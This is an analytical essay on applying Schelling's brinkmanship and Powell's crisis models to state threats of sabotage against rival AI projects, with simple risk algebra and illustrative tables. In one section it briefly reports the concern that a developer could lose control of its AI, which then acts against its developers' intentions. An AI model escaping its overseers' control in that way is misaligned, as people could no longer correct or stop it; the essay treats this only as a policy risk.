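# The threat that leaves something to chance as a basis for threats against rival AI projects

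## Why a threat to attack a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe

In nuclear strategy, a threat that leaves something to chance is a threat to create or continue a risk of disaster that the threatener does not fully control, rather than a threat to cause the disaster deliberately. The American economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities but neither could easily convince the other that it would start a war on purpose. Since 2025 the idea has had a possible new use, because some writers on AI policy expect states to threaten each other's most advanced AI projects with sabotage. Sabotage here means any forcible interference, from covert cyber operations to missile strikes on data centers (the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI systems). If the state that hosts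 the project has nuclear weapons, it may not believe such a threat, which is the problem Schelling started with.

### Two kinds of threat

Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something by making them fear the consequences. Compellence, a term Schelling introduced in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, means making someone act, including making them stop or undo what they have already begun. The two differ mostly in timing and in who has to make the first move. A state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, indefinitely if the threat works. To compel, it has to start something unpleasant and continue until the other side gives way, so it needs a deadline and an action it can itself tolerate for as long as the pressure takes to work. It also has to make clear how much it is demanding, especially if it wants the other side to go back rather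 than just stop, because it then has to specify how far.

A threat against an AI project will often be partly deterrence and partly compellence. Before the state where the project runs (the developer) begins the forbidden work, the state making the threat (the threatener) is trying to deter it. Once the computers are running, the threatener wants the developer to change course. Schelling counted threats meant to stop something already under way, such as a blockade or a series of overflights, as partly compellence, because the threatener may have to act first instead of waiting. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence, so the threatener is at a disadvantage once the work has begun.

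Both kinds of threat need a promise to withhold the harm if the victim complies. Schelling explained in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, that the harm has to depend on what the victim does, and the victim has to know it. A developer that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to stop its project and some reason to speed it up.

Strategists also distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden act look likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm that would outweigh the act's benefits. Against an AI project, denial means wrecking the project so that the developer gets nothing for its money. Punishment means hurting the developer somewhere else, for instance in its trade or its armed forces. The developer can also use both methods to discourage attacks, as Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organization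 RAND, explains in a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. It can harden and hide its data centers, which is denial, or promise to retaliate, which is punishment. If the developer has nuclear weapons, the threatener has to consider possible nuclear retaliation in everything it does.

### When the moment comes

A threat is credible to the extent that its target believes the threatener would carry it out. Schelling introduced the problem by saying that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether the United States would fire its missiles at Russia if Russia attacked France.

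Suppose an American president has promised to fire nuclear missiles at the Soviet Union if it attacks France, and the Soviet army attacks anyway. The promise has already failed to prevent the attack. Firing the missiles would bring Soviet missiles down on American cities and would not give France back what it had lost, so the president has strong reasons to hold fire or to do something much smaller. Soviet planners and the French can work this out in advance, so the threat will look like a bluff even if the president meant it.

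As a very tentative first approximation, Schelling suggested that a state has to persuade others that it would fight beyond its borders at great cost, but not that it would defend its own territory. A threat to attack an AI project in a rival's country therefore needs this persuasion. It is harder to believe than the American threat to fight for France in one respect, because the threatener would be starting the violence rather than answering an attack, and doing so over a technology whose eventual powers it can only estimate. It is easier to believe in another respect, because a strike on a data center might stop the project, whereas missiles fired at Russia could not have saved France.

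Governments have sometimes tried to make such threats believable by seeming less than fully in control of themselves. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling granted that such displays can impress people, but he doubted that a government that has to look responsible in the rest of its foreign policy could rely on them for long. He thought the Soviets would always expect an American government to reconsider and find a way to give them one more chance.

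A stronger way to make a threat believable is to remove one's own way out. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight if the enemy keeps coming, and the enemy can see this. This works well for deterrence, because the army only has to stay where it is, but badly for compellence. Schelling observed that when someone holding a large bomb threatens to throw it unless another person moves, the threat is not believable until the bomb is in the air, which is too late to prevent the damage. A state that wants to halt computers on another continent has no obvious way to remove its own choice. It can announce a red line and accept the embarrassment of not enforcing it, but that embarrassment is minor compared with a nuclear war, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have left plenty of red lines unenforced in the past decade.

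He also notes that some threats are believable on their own, because carrying them out would plainly be in the threatener's interest once the other side had acted. Whether a threat to attack an AI project could be one of these depends on how bad the threatener thinks the finished AI would be and on how the developer could retaliate.

### Why the rival can always hit back

The French example works only if the Soviet Union could still hit American cities after an American attack. In the 1950s many commentators assumed that either side could retaliate in this way. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be a folly. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, pointed out that this assumes the ten bombs would arrive. Even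 if the ten bombers were at ten separate bases, each in an extremely strong shelter, any given bomber would have only about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. On his account, deterrence depends on the ability to strike second, and a count of weapons before the war is a poor guide to that ability.

Wohlstetter listed what a force needs to strike second. It must be affordable and reasonably safe from accidents in peacetime. It must survive the enemy's attack, and someone must then be able to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must have the range to reach enemy territory, get past its air defenses, and destroy their targets even if the enemy has built shelters or evacuated its cities. An enemy can pick whichever of these six requirements looks hardest to meet and try to make it harder.

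A force that can clear all six is a secure second-strike force. States build one by putting missiles on submarines and moving trucks, keeping some bombers in the air, and burying other weapons deep underground. When both sides have one, a state that deliberately launches a nuclear attack cannot disarm its victim and loses its own cities in the reply, even if it has more warheads. *The Anatomy of Deterrence* (1959), an article in the journal *World Politics*, says American strategy rests on the premise that no result of a total war could be good enough to justify the losses. It adds that the bad outcome need not be certain, since a large chance of it is enough.

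In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show that nuclear weapons can protect even a weak state. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it, but its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion.

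A limited, non-nuclear strike on a data center would not necessarily bring nuclear missiles in return, because the developer's threat to retaliate is also hard to believe. If it answered the loss of some buildings with a nuclear attack, it would lose its cities too, and the threatener knows that. Mueller is certain that some attacks are small or ambiguous enough to carry little or no danger of a nuclear response, but thinks nobody is likely to know in advance exactly where the limit is. So a threatener considering a strike would probably worry less about an immediate, deliberate nuclear response than about a series of smaller retaliations that the two sides fail to stop. The developer can see this worry, which gives it a reason to expect the threatener to back down.

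### Two fears about a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the fullest argument for why a state would run such a risk over a computing project. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The quickest route they see to it is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without people. They imagine an AI system that does first-rate AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, and then 10,000 copies of it, which in principle would supply the labor of a million researchers. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

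One fear is that a rival's AI project succeeds. The rival might then be able to find the submarines and mobile launchers that make up other states' second-strike forces, or build a missile defense that works. Either would let it attack without fear of retaliation. Hendrycks and his coauthors call the result a strategic monopoly, in which the other states survive on whatever terms the winner chooses. States have considered attacking for similar reasons before. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, but did not go ahead.

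The other fear is that the rival loses control of its AI, so that the system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is the likely result of using AI to build better AI at full speed with present safeguards, and the damage would spread beyond the developer's borders. They also expect a race to make governments careless. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, but officials who believe they are about to lose a race for superintelligence might accept a risk of losing control above 10 percent. Because of these two fears, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

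Fearon doubts that AI will cancel the protection that nuclear weapons give. To do so, it would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. The strike would require finding and destroying every submarine, truck and hidden warhead at about the same time, through many thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. The defender could also add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country ahead of time. Fearon concludes that the danger is too unlikely to justify a preventive attack.

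If Fearon is right, a state that threatens a rival's AI project will keep its own nuclear deterrent whatever the rival builds. It therefore has less reason to risk a war, and the developer has less reason to believe that it would. If he is wrong, the state has a pressing reason to act while its missiles still protect it, which makes its threat more credible. But the developer then has correspondingly more to gain from the project and is more tempted to continue despite the threat. The fear of losing control of an AI system is a separate issue, on which Fearon offers no considered view. Aiming missiles at the developer's cities does not protect a state from an AI system that nobody controls.

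Leaders' beliefs may matter more than who is right. Mueller argues, about stability in general, that a government that wrongly thinks a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence has the same motive to attack as one that rightly thinks so. But he also cautions that China's leaders might be content to let American companies get there first and then copy them, in which case they would want spies inside the American projects and would gain little from wrecking them.

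As of December 2026, AI systems do a growing share of AI research, under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days' skilled work, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (November 21, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

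If that date is anywhere near right, a government that fears a rival's project has perhaps a year or two to decide what to do about it. A threat to start a war over the project would be hard to believe, for the same reasons that made the French doubt the Americans. Schelling's answer in the nuclear case was that a state can threaten to raise a danger that neither side fully controls. It is much less clear whether a state could credibly make that kind of threat against an AI project.

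## How a shared risk of disaster puts pressure on a rival

Schelling's solution to this problem was to threaten a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, explains the idea with two people in a boat. If one tells the other to row or he will tip the boat over and drown them both, the other will not believe him. If he starts rocking the boat so that it may tip over, the other will take him more seriously. The person rocking the boat only has to be willing to run some chance of drowning until the other starts rowing, and the other can see that he is already running it.

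### How the pressure builds

In a dispute between states, the threatener begins with an action short of full-scale war that might lead to one. One of Schelling's examples was sending an armored column to Berlin if the Soviet Union closed the roads to the city. Once the column is on its way, both sides face a chance of general war that neither fully controls. The chance lasts as long as the confrontation does, and the Soviet Union can end it by reopening the roads. Every further week of refusal adds to the total danger, so at some point keeping the roads closed may no longer seem worth it. Schelling compared a 1 percent weekly risk of an enormous disaster to a steady weekly loss of 1 percent of what the disaster would destroy, though he warned readers to take the comparison loosely. The length of a conflict also matters in Schram's formal model in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*,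 where a state's conventional forces affect how long a war lasts and how likely an accidental nuclear exchange becomes.

In a more extreme example, a European country with a few nuclear weapons wants Soviet troops out of Hungary. If it threatens to devastate the Soviet Union, the Soviets will ignore the threat, because carrying it out would be suicidal. So it sends one nuclear missile a day over Soviet territory, each with a random device that sets off the warhead somewhere unless the Soviets shoot the missile down first. The country never says it will start a general war, and the Soviets may well believe it will do everything it can to avoid one. But with warheads going off now and then, and the Soviets responding however they feel they must, neither government can be sure of preventing a general war. Schelling offered this as an analogy for less bizarre actions, such as the column to Berlin,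 where it is harder to see that the pressure comes from the risk of war.

The risk has to be small enough for the threatener to accept, because it begins before the rival can comply. Suppose a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, and the driver floors the accelerator and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver can make this threat only by starting to carry it out, and the car may crash before the hitchhiker understands the demand. The driver therefore needs a speed that is frightening but probably survivable. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty, no such speed would exist, and the hitchhiker would know that.

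In ordinary deterrence, nothing happens unless the rival misbehaves, so a threat that is larger than necessary does little harm as long as the rival believes it. But a threat that creates danger immediately defeats its own purpose if it is too large.

Threatening a moderate risk of war also protects a state against its own misjudgments. The threat may fail because the rival cares more about the dispute than anyone realized, or has lost control of the allies who are doing the fighting. A state that threatened a certain, deliberate attack if the rival crossed some line must then start the war or show that it was bluffing. A state that threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war can carry out its threat and still have a 95 percent chance of avoiding war. If no war follows, that doesn't show the threat was empty, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

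Schelling used this reasoning to reinterpret the American troops in Western Europe. Strategists called them a trip wire, on the theory that a Soviet attack on them would automatically set off a general war. He proposed thinking of a series of trip wires, each of which might or might not set off the war, with the daily probability of war rising as the attacker passes from one to the next. On this view, a force too small to win can still deter an attack, because fighting it raises the risk of general war. If the reasoning carries over to AI, sabotage too weak to stop a project could still put pressure on the developer, provided it raised the chance of a war.

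### The climbers and the chess players

Schelling called the deliberate use of such risks brinkmanship. He described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the drop, and objected to the usual picture of it as the edge of a cliff. If two climbers are roped together on the slope, one who takes a few steps down may slip despite his best efforts and drag his partner with him, and neither can tell exactly how much each step adds to the danger. He can therefore frighten his partner without giving any sign that he wants to fall. At a sharp edge he would have to threaten to jump, and his partner would have little to fear, since he could stand there safely and has no wish to die.

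The other illustration is a modified game of chess, from "The Manipulation of Risk", a later chapter of *Arms and Influence*. Besides the usual results, the game can end in "disaster", which is worse for both players than losing. In Schelling's first version, disaster follows automatically if one player's knight and the other player's queen are both across the center line. Competent players will never let this happen. If one player gets a knight across first, the other won't move the queen across, because that would mean knowingly choosing disaster, so the effect is the same as if the rules forbade the move.

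In the second version, the referee rolls a die once the two pieces are across and declares disaster only if it shows a one. If the pieces are still there after the next move, the referee rolls again. A player can now send his queen across when the enemy knight is already there, and hope that his opponent pulls back. A single roll carries a one-in-six chance of disaster, and four rolls together carry slightly more than an even chance. Each player wants the rolling to stop but wants the other to retreat. Two good players can therefore end in disaster even though neither made a move that was certain to cause it.

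### The last clear chance

The automatic version of the game depends on what lawyers call the last clear chance. Before a collision there is often a period when only one party can still prevent it, and the law holds that party responsible. Schelling pointed out that in strategy this party is often at a disadvantage, because it has to be the one to turn aside. An army that burns the bridge behind it leaves the last chance to the enemy. The Greek commander Xenophon, when he had to charge a hill, left the last chance to its defenders by giving them a way to escape. Gandhi's followers could stop trains by lying on the tracks because, if a train can stop faster than the protesters can get up, there comes a point when only the driver can prevent their deaths.

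In the dice version of the chess game, disaster may come on the first roll or the tenth, so a player cannot wait until the last safe moment to withdraw. This puts pressure on both players from the start. It also weakens the advantage of having moved first, since either player can stop the rolling by retreating. If both sides can still back out, they are in a contest of nerves. Schelling therefore preferred that the threatener create the risk through moves that are hard to reverse, so that only the rival's withdrawal can reduce the danger.

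### Where the chance comes from

In chess, a die supplies the chance, but between governments the obvious source is accidents. In 1960 people worried that radar operators might mistake a meteor for a missile. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, replied that accidents do not cause wars by themselves, because somebody still has to decide to attack. They become dangerous when both sides believe that striking first is a large advantage. If a leader with vulnerable missiles sees a suspicious radar trace, he has a few minutes to decide whether to launch them or risk losing them. He also knows that the rival's leaders may be just as nervous about him. If his missiles can survive an attack, he can wait for better evidence. Schelling therefore argued that keeping some bombers permanently in the air might make war less likely, even if it led to more accidents.

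Each side can also misread what the other is doing. Suppose a state explodes a single nuclear weapon on a rival's territory as a reprisal. The victim may correctly see this as an isolated act and decide against all-out war, but it will probably retaliate in some way. The exchange might then taper off or grow until one side launches everything, and neither side understands the other well enough to predict which will happen.

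Subordinates and allies may act on their own. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow, one of several incidents that Pauly and McDermott cite in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). Two governments may also each misjudge how firmly the other is committed and end up in positions that neither will abandon, particularly if whoever backs down first would be militarily exposed for a while.

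Schelling gave most weight to the way governments make decisions. Even fairly calm leaders may act differently depending on who happens to be in the room, which studies their staff have finished, and how forcefully a particular adviser argues. They may have delegated part of the decision to someone who would choose differently. Secrecy limits how much they can prepare, and some preparations would require them to admit in advance that they might break the law. He concluded that no government has a firm plan even for all the important contingencies it can foresee, so none can fully predict its own behavior.

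### Why this differs from bluffing

A threat that leaves something to chance sounds like a threat that one "may" attack, but Schelling thought the ordinary "may" was usually weak. A government that says it may retaliate admits that it will decide when the time comes, and its rival can guess that it will then prefer not to. In 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, proposed that the United States keep for itself the decision about when, where and how to respond to aggression, and leave the enemy uncertain about it. This uncertainty is about American intentions, which the enemy may think it can already guess.

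The situation changes if the United States has put troops in or near a threatened country and is unsure whether it could stay out of a fight. The enemy may be certain that American leaders want to avoid war and still worry that they will fail. The climber on the slope really may fall, whereas a bluffer wants the rival to believe in a danger he doesn't intend to create.

### What has to be true for it to work

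Schelling's examples imply five conditions, though he did not list them himself. The risk must be real, both sides must recognize it, it must fall on both of them, the threatener must be able to adjust it, and it must go away when the rival complies.

A government cannot create the risk just by announcing it. Schelling joked that it is no use telling the enemy that one was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. The government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as introducing new weapons or widening the area of fighting, and the rival has to notice the danger. The government need not point it out, and governments seldom like to advertise that they are prone to disastrous errors. Schelling even thought that such a threat could work without the threatening government's knowledge, if Soviet leaders saw that their aggressive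 moves put American forces on alert and made a false alarm more likely. But a government that does not know it is creating a risk cannot limit that risk.

Sharing the risk is mostly a burden for the threatener, which would prefer a danger that fell on the rival alone. But against a nuclear-armed rival, it usually has no comparable threat that is safe for itself. Its own exposure limits how far it can go, so it needs to be able to adjust the danger, though it can never do so exactly. Schelling compared the brink to an irregular slope, where neither the climber nor anyone watching could be sure how steep the next few steps would be.

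The last condition is hard to meet. The rival must be able to comply before the accumulated risk becomes intolerable to the threatener too. The danger must then fall, which the threatener may not be able to bring about alone. Schelling noted that after a crisis both sides may have their forces on extraordinary alert, with each afraid to relax first in case the other attacks. The alert makes false alarms more likely, so some of the danger can outlast the dispute. A rival who expects this has less reason to give way.

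### Whether the risk is still a choice

A leader who can send an armored column can usually call it back. Critics have therefore objected that the risk remains a choice, and that the rival can wait for the threatener to lose its nerve. Schelling conceded in a footnote that starting a risk one can stop does not necessarily win the dispute, since the rival may hold out in this way. But he thought it still improved the threatener's position, because the rival would no longer win if nobody acted. Both sides are now in danger, and either can end it only by giving something up.

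The threatener has also chosen only a risk of war. It decides each day whether to leave the column in place, but an incident outside its control could then set off a larger fight. A government that would never choose war outright may well accept a small chance of it for a day, so the rival can believe that it will take that risk.

The political scientist Robert Powell raised a deeper difficulty in 1985, which Pauly and McDermott discuss. If both sides can retaliate after any attack and their leaders remain rational, nobody gains by turning a limited fight into an unlimited one, so the fight should stay limited. The threat would then depend on someone acting irrationally, which Powell considered so implausible that nothing was really left to chance. Schelling's own argument about accidents lends this some support. If secure missiles let a leader wait out a false alarm, they also remove one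 of the main ways a crisis could slip into war.

Schelling's reply rests on how imperfectly governments make decisions. Leaders act on incomplete evidence and through other people, and they may think they are stopping short of disaster when they are not. He added that even a responsible government finds it hard to guarantee that it will act with moderation in every circumstance. This seems right, but it means the size of the risk depends on how particular governments behave under pressure, which we cannot determine from theory alone.

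A machine could remove the choice altogether. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and provokes total war if the wrong combination comes up. Both sides know the odds, and the owner cannot switch it off until the rival complies. He noted that the more automatic the device is, the less reason the rival has to test the owner's nerve, which would shorten the period of danger. No government has gone that far, but the Soviet Union built a semiautonomous system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites it as one precedent in its study of automated nuclear launch as a form of brinkmanship.

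Pauly and McDermott think the risk of disaster can remain even when leaders keep the choice. Leaders cannot control every incident, but they do choose how to respond, and fear, anger or humiliation may push them into a response they would reject on reflection. Each side knows this about the other, so each has reason to worry even while both control their weapons. Pauly and McDermott accuse Schelling of leaving human beings out of his theory. This is somewhat unfair, since his chapter mentions panic and the emotional limits of people making decisions in a crisis, though they develop the point much further than he did. But if much of the risk comes from how frightened or angry particular people become, the threatener will have trouble adjusting that risk, because it cannot know in advance how they will react to its next step.

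## How much risk such a threat needs and how much the threatener can bear

A threat of this kind must put the developer in enough danger to make it stop, but not so much that the threatener would be better off leaving the project alone. Simple algebra gives a minimum and a maximum for the risk. It shows what these limits depend on and how easily the minimum can exceed the maximum, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a war over a data center really is.

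### The least risk that makes the developer stop

Suppose the developer gains V if it carries on and no war follows, gets 0 if it stops, and loses D in a war. If q is the chance of war when it carries on, then carrying on is worth (1 − q)V − qD on average. The developer has no reason to continue once this falls to zero, which happens when

q ≥ V / (V + D).

A threat meets the effectiveness condition when it creates enough risk of war that the developer does better by stopping. A developer that would gain 30 from the project and lose 70 in a war should stop once the risk of war reaches 30 percent. If it would lose 270 in a war, a risk of 10 percent would be enough. The threat can therefore work even when war is unlikely, if war would be much worse for the developer than giving up the project.

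Theorists call the break-even value of q the critical risk, an idea from the American strategist Daniel Ellsberg. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a reprint of a lecture on coercion he gave in Boston in March 1959, describes a victim who can resist or comply and a threatener who can then accept defeat or punish. The victim only has to find punishment plausible enough, not certain. Ellsberg suggested binding commitments and shows of irrationality, both of which Schelling also discussed, as well as leaving the victim unsure what would be rational. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, also from the 1959 lectures, analyzes states' choice between striking first and waiting, where a similar break-even probability matters.

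Ellsberg also stressed that the payoffs and risks are subjective. A threatener needs to know what the developer thinks the project is worth, which may be very different from its actual worth.

The threatener also needs to know what the developer expects to happen if it stops. The formula assumes that the developer loses nothing by stopping, but it may fall behind rivals that keep working. If it loses S by stopping, the critical risk becomes (V + S)/(V + D). With V at 30, D at 70 and S at 20, the risk the threat needs rises from 30 to 50 percent. A threatener that held back its own AI projects could reduce S, and therefore the necessary risk, without making anyone more afraid of war.

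### The most risk the threatener can accept

Some rival developers will carry on however large the threat. They may value the prize too highly, disbelieve the danger, or be unable to restrain their own companies. Let s be the share of possible rivals that behave like this. The threatener doesn't know in advance whether it faces one of them, so it has to consider how much risk it may end up running. If every rival gave way to a large enough threat, the threatener would rarely have to run the risk and would hardly need to worry about its size.

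Suppose the threatener loses L if the project succeeds, and a larger amount W in a war. If it does nothing, it loses L. If it makes the threat, a share 1 − s of rivals stop, which costs it nothing. The remaining share s carry on, and each of these cases costs it qW + (1 − q)L on average. The threat is worth making only if

s[qW + (1 − q)L] < L,

which rearranges to

q < L(1 − s) / (s(W − L)).

This is the acceptability condition. More defiant rivals lower the limit, because the threatener then runs the risk more often without getting anything for it. A larger L raises the limit, because war is then not much worse than what the threatener is trying to prevent.

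Both conditions get their names from *Brinkmanship*, a chapter on the Cuban missile crisis in the textbook *Games of Strategy* by the economists Avinash Dixit, Susan Skeath and their coauthors. The chapter gives the Soviet Union 2 points for keeping its missiles in Cuba, −4 for withdrawing them and −8 for nuclear war. With these payoffs, an ordinary Soviet government withdraws only if the risk of war exceeds 60 percent. A hard-line government prefers war to the humiliation of withdrawing, so no risk of war would make it withdraw. The United States gets 1 point if the missiles leave, −2 if they stay and −10 in a war.

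If the chance that the Soviet leaders are hard-liners is below about 27 percent, the United States would gain even by threatening certain war, assuming the Soviets believed it. Between 27 and 38 percent, it has to threaten a risk of war instead. Above 38 percent, any risk large enough to work is too large for the United States to accept. President Kennedy put the chance that his blockade would lead to war at between one in three and even. The chapter treats this as his estimate of how likely the Soviets were to be hard-liners, so by its numbers he may have had no good threat. The chapter presents its payoffs as guesses, but the same three ranges appear with many other payoffs, though their boundaries may differ.

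Treating s as a fixed share is a simplification. Real developers' critical risks would vary, so a somewhat larger risk would stop somewhat more of them. The threatener would have to consider how many more rivals each extra percentage point of risk would stop.

### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for an AI project. In every row, the developer loses 70 and the threatener loses 100 if there is a war, and the threatener loses 40 if the project succeeds.

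| Case | V | s | Least risk that works | Most risk the threatener accepts | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.44 |
| More defiant rivals | 30 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.17 | none |
| A more valuable project | 70 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.44 | none |

In the starting case, the threatener would choose a risk of about 30 percent, the lowest that works. Its average loss is then about 35, compared with 40 if it made no threat. For this modest gain it accepts an 18 percent chance of war, because 60 percent of rivals carry on and each of these confrontations has a 30 percent chance of ending in war.

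Whether a threat is worth making depends on the share of rivals who are defiant. If that share were below 40 percent, the threatener would gain even from threatening certain war, as long as the developer believed it. Above about 69 percent, no threat is worth making. Threatening a risk of war is therefore clearly better than threatening certain war when the share is between 40 and 69 percent, or when the developer would not believe a threat of certain war. The second case may matter more, because threats of certain war are so hard to believe.

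The usable range of risk is also narrow compared with the mistakes leaders are likely to make. In a hypothetical example in *Brinkmanship*, Kennedy thinks there is a 35 percent chance that he faces hard-liners, so he can accept a risk of war of up to 70 percent, and he creates a risk of 65 percent. If the Soviets dislike withdrawing slightly more than he supposes (−5 points instead of −4), they will not withdraw unless the risk exceeds 70 percent, and his threat fails. If the chance of hard-liners is really 40 percent, his limit is only 56 percent and he has already exceeded it.

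The chapter advises a leader this uncertain to start well below the necessary risk and raise it gradually. It suggests that Kennedy's televised speech might have carried a risk of about 1 percent, and that starting the blockade and then leaking bombing plans might each have added more. He could learn about the Soviets from their response to each step, but war might begin while he was still finding out where the limits were.

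### How small risks add up

Raising the risk gradually means running it repeatedly, so the total risk accumulates. If each round of a confrontation carries a 5 percent chance of war, the chance of getting through five rounds without war is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent, which leaves a total risk of about 23 percent. After seven rounds the total is 30 percent, enough to stop the developer in the starting case, and the twelfth round takes it past the threatener's limit of 44 percent.

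This sum is the total risk as seen before the confrontation starts. Once some rounds have passed without a war, only the risk in the remaining rounds matters to the developer. Suppose its project needs seven rounds to finish and four have passed. The last three carry a total risk of about 14 percent, less than half of what would make the developer stop. If it was willing to start, it now has even less reason to give up. To keep the remaining risk at 30 percent, the threatener would have to raise the risk to about 11 percent a round with three rounds left, or to 30 percent with one left. A steady risk per round therefore puts less pressure on a project as it nears completion, and the threatener may feel pressed to escalate just when the developer is least inclined to stop.

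### A crisis as an auction

The threats described so far carry a risk that the threatener fixes in advance and cannot withdraw. In most crises, though, either side can back down at any time. Robert Powell, who questioned in 1985 whether rational leaders would leave anything to chance, spent much of the next three decades modeling such crises. *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship* (Powell 2009), a chapter from his 1990 book, describes a crisis as a contest in which states compete by taking risks until one finds the risk too high and withdraws.

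Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, compared this contest to an auction in which states bid risk instead of money. The state willing to run the greater risk wins, but both states run whatever risk has built up by the time the loser quits. If one would tolerate a 20 percent risk and the other 12 percent, the crisis ends when the risk reaches 12 percent.

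Powell defined a state's resolve as the greatest risk it would run if doing so were certain to bring victory. His formula is the same as the one for the critical risk above, including the cost of stopping. In the starting case, the developer's resolve is 30 percent. The threatener's is L/W, or 40 percent, since all it gains by winning is avoiding the loss of 40.

If both sides knew these numbers, there would be no crisis. The developer would know that the threatener could always outlast it, so it would stop at once instead of running a risk and stopping later. If the project were worth 70, the developer's resolve would be 50 percent and the threatener would give way instead. The two sides don't need the exact figures, as long as both know whose resolve is greater.

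Crises happen in this model because each side has private information about its own resolve, so both can believe they are likely to win. As a crisis continues, each learns that the other is tougher than it thought. A state should bid much less than its full resolve, because holding out longer makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent.

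The danger is greatest when the balance of resolve is unclear. The total risk is low when one state is confident that the other is weak, rises as that state becomes less sure, and falls again once it is fairly confident that the other is tough. A dispute over superintelligence would probably start with a very unclear balance, since neither government could know what the finished system would be worth to itself, let alone to the other.

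Powell also cites the economist Barry Nalebuff's finding that the total risk states run does not depend on how quickly the danger grows, because both sides quit sooner when it grows faster. This assumes that states care about the risk but not about how long the crisis lasts. An AI developer does care how long it lasts, because it may be able to finish the project before the crisis ends, so a threatener facing it has more reason to hurry than Nalebuff's result suggests.

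### Why the more resolute side may lose

*Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell, 1987) found that the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails, and that some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolute opponent. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) showed that a state can even become less likely to prevail as its resolve increases.

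The auction model suggests one way the less resolved side can win. How far a state will go depends on its own resolve and on how tough each state thinks the other is. A state with a reputation for toughness can press harder because it expects its opponent to quit early, and the opponent does quit earlier because it fears a long contest. A threatener that cares a great deal about stopping a project could therefore lose to a developer that cares less but has a reputation for being tougher.

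The 1988 model also implies that correcting misperceptions can make a crisis less stable. A developer that wrongly believes the threatener is far more determined may abandon its project immediately. If better intelligence corrects the mistake, the developer may decide to resist, which starts a crisis that the mistake would have prevented. In these models, then, governments are not always safer when they know more about each other's intentions, though they often assume they are and may usually be right.

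### More force and more risk

In these early models the balance of military strength has almost no effect on who wins. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, changed this by letting the challenger choose how much force to use. More force improves its chance of winning the fight but adds to the risk of nuclear war. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. When extra force raises the risk more sharply, severe conflict becomes less likely and minor conflict more likely. If this carries over to AI, a strong fear that strikes would escalate might lead to fewer strikes but more smaller-scale sabotage.

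The trade-off matters particularly here because force against an AI project can damage the project as well as frighten its owner. Suppose the sabotage in the starting case also has an even chance of ruining the project if no war follows. Carrying on is then worth less to the developer, so the risk needed to stop it falls from 30 to about 18 percent. The threatener's limit rises from 44 to about 58 percent, because the sabotage may spare it the loss of 40 even if the rival carries on. The same change restores a usable range in the two cases that had none. But sabotage strong enough to do this may also push the risk of war above the threatener's limit.

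*Threading the Needle* (2025) makes a similar point about threats of conventional attack against nuclear-armed states. Such a threat can succeed only if the state making it has a limited option that can achieve its military aim without escalating further than it wants. Whether sabotage of an AI project meets this condition depends on the type of sabotage.

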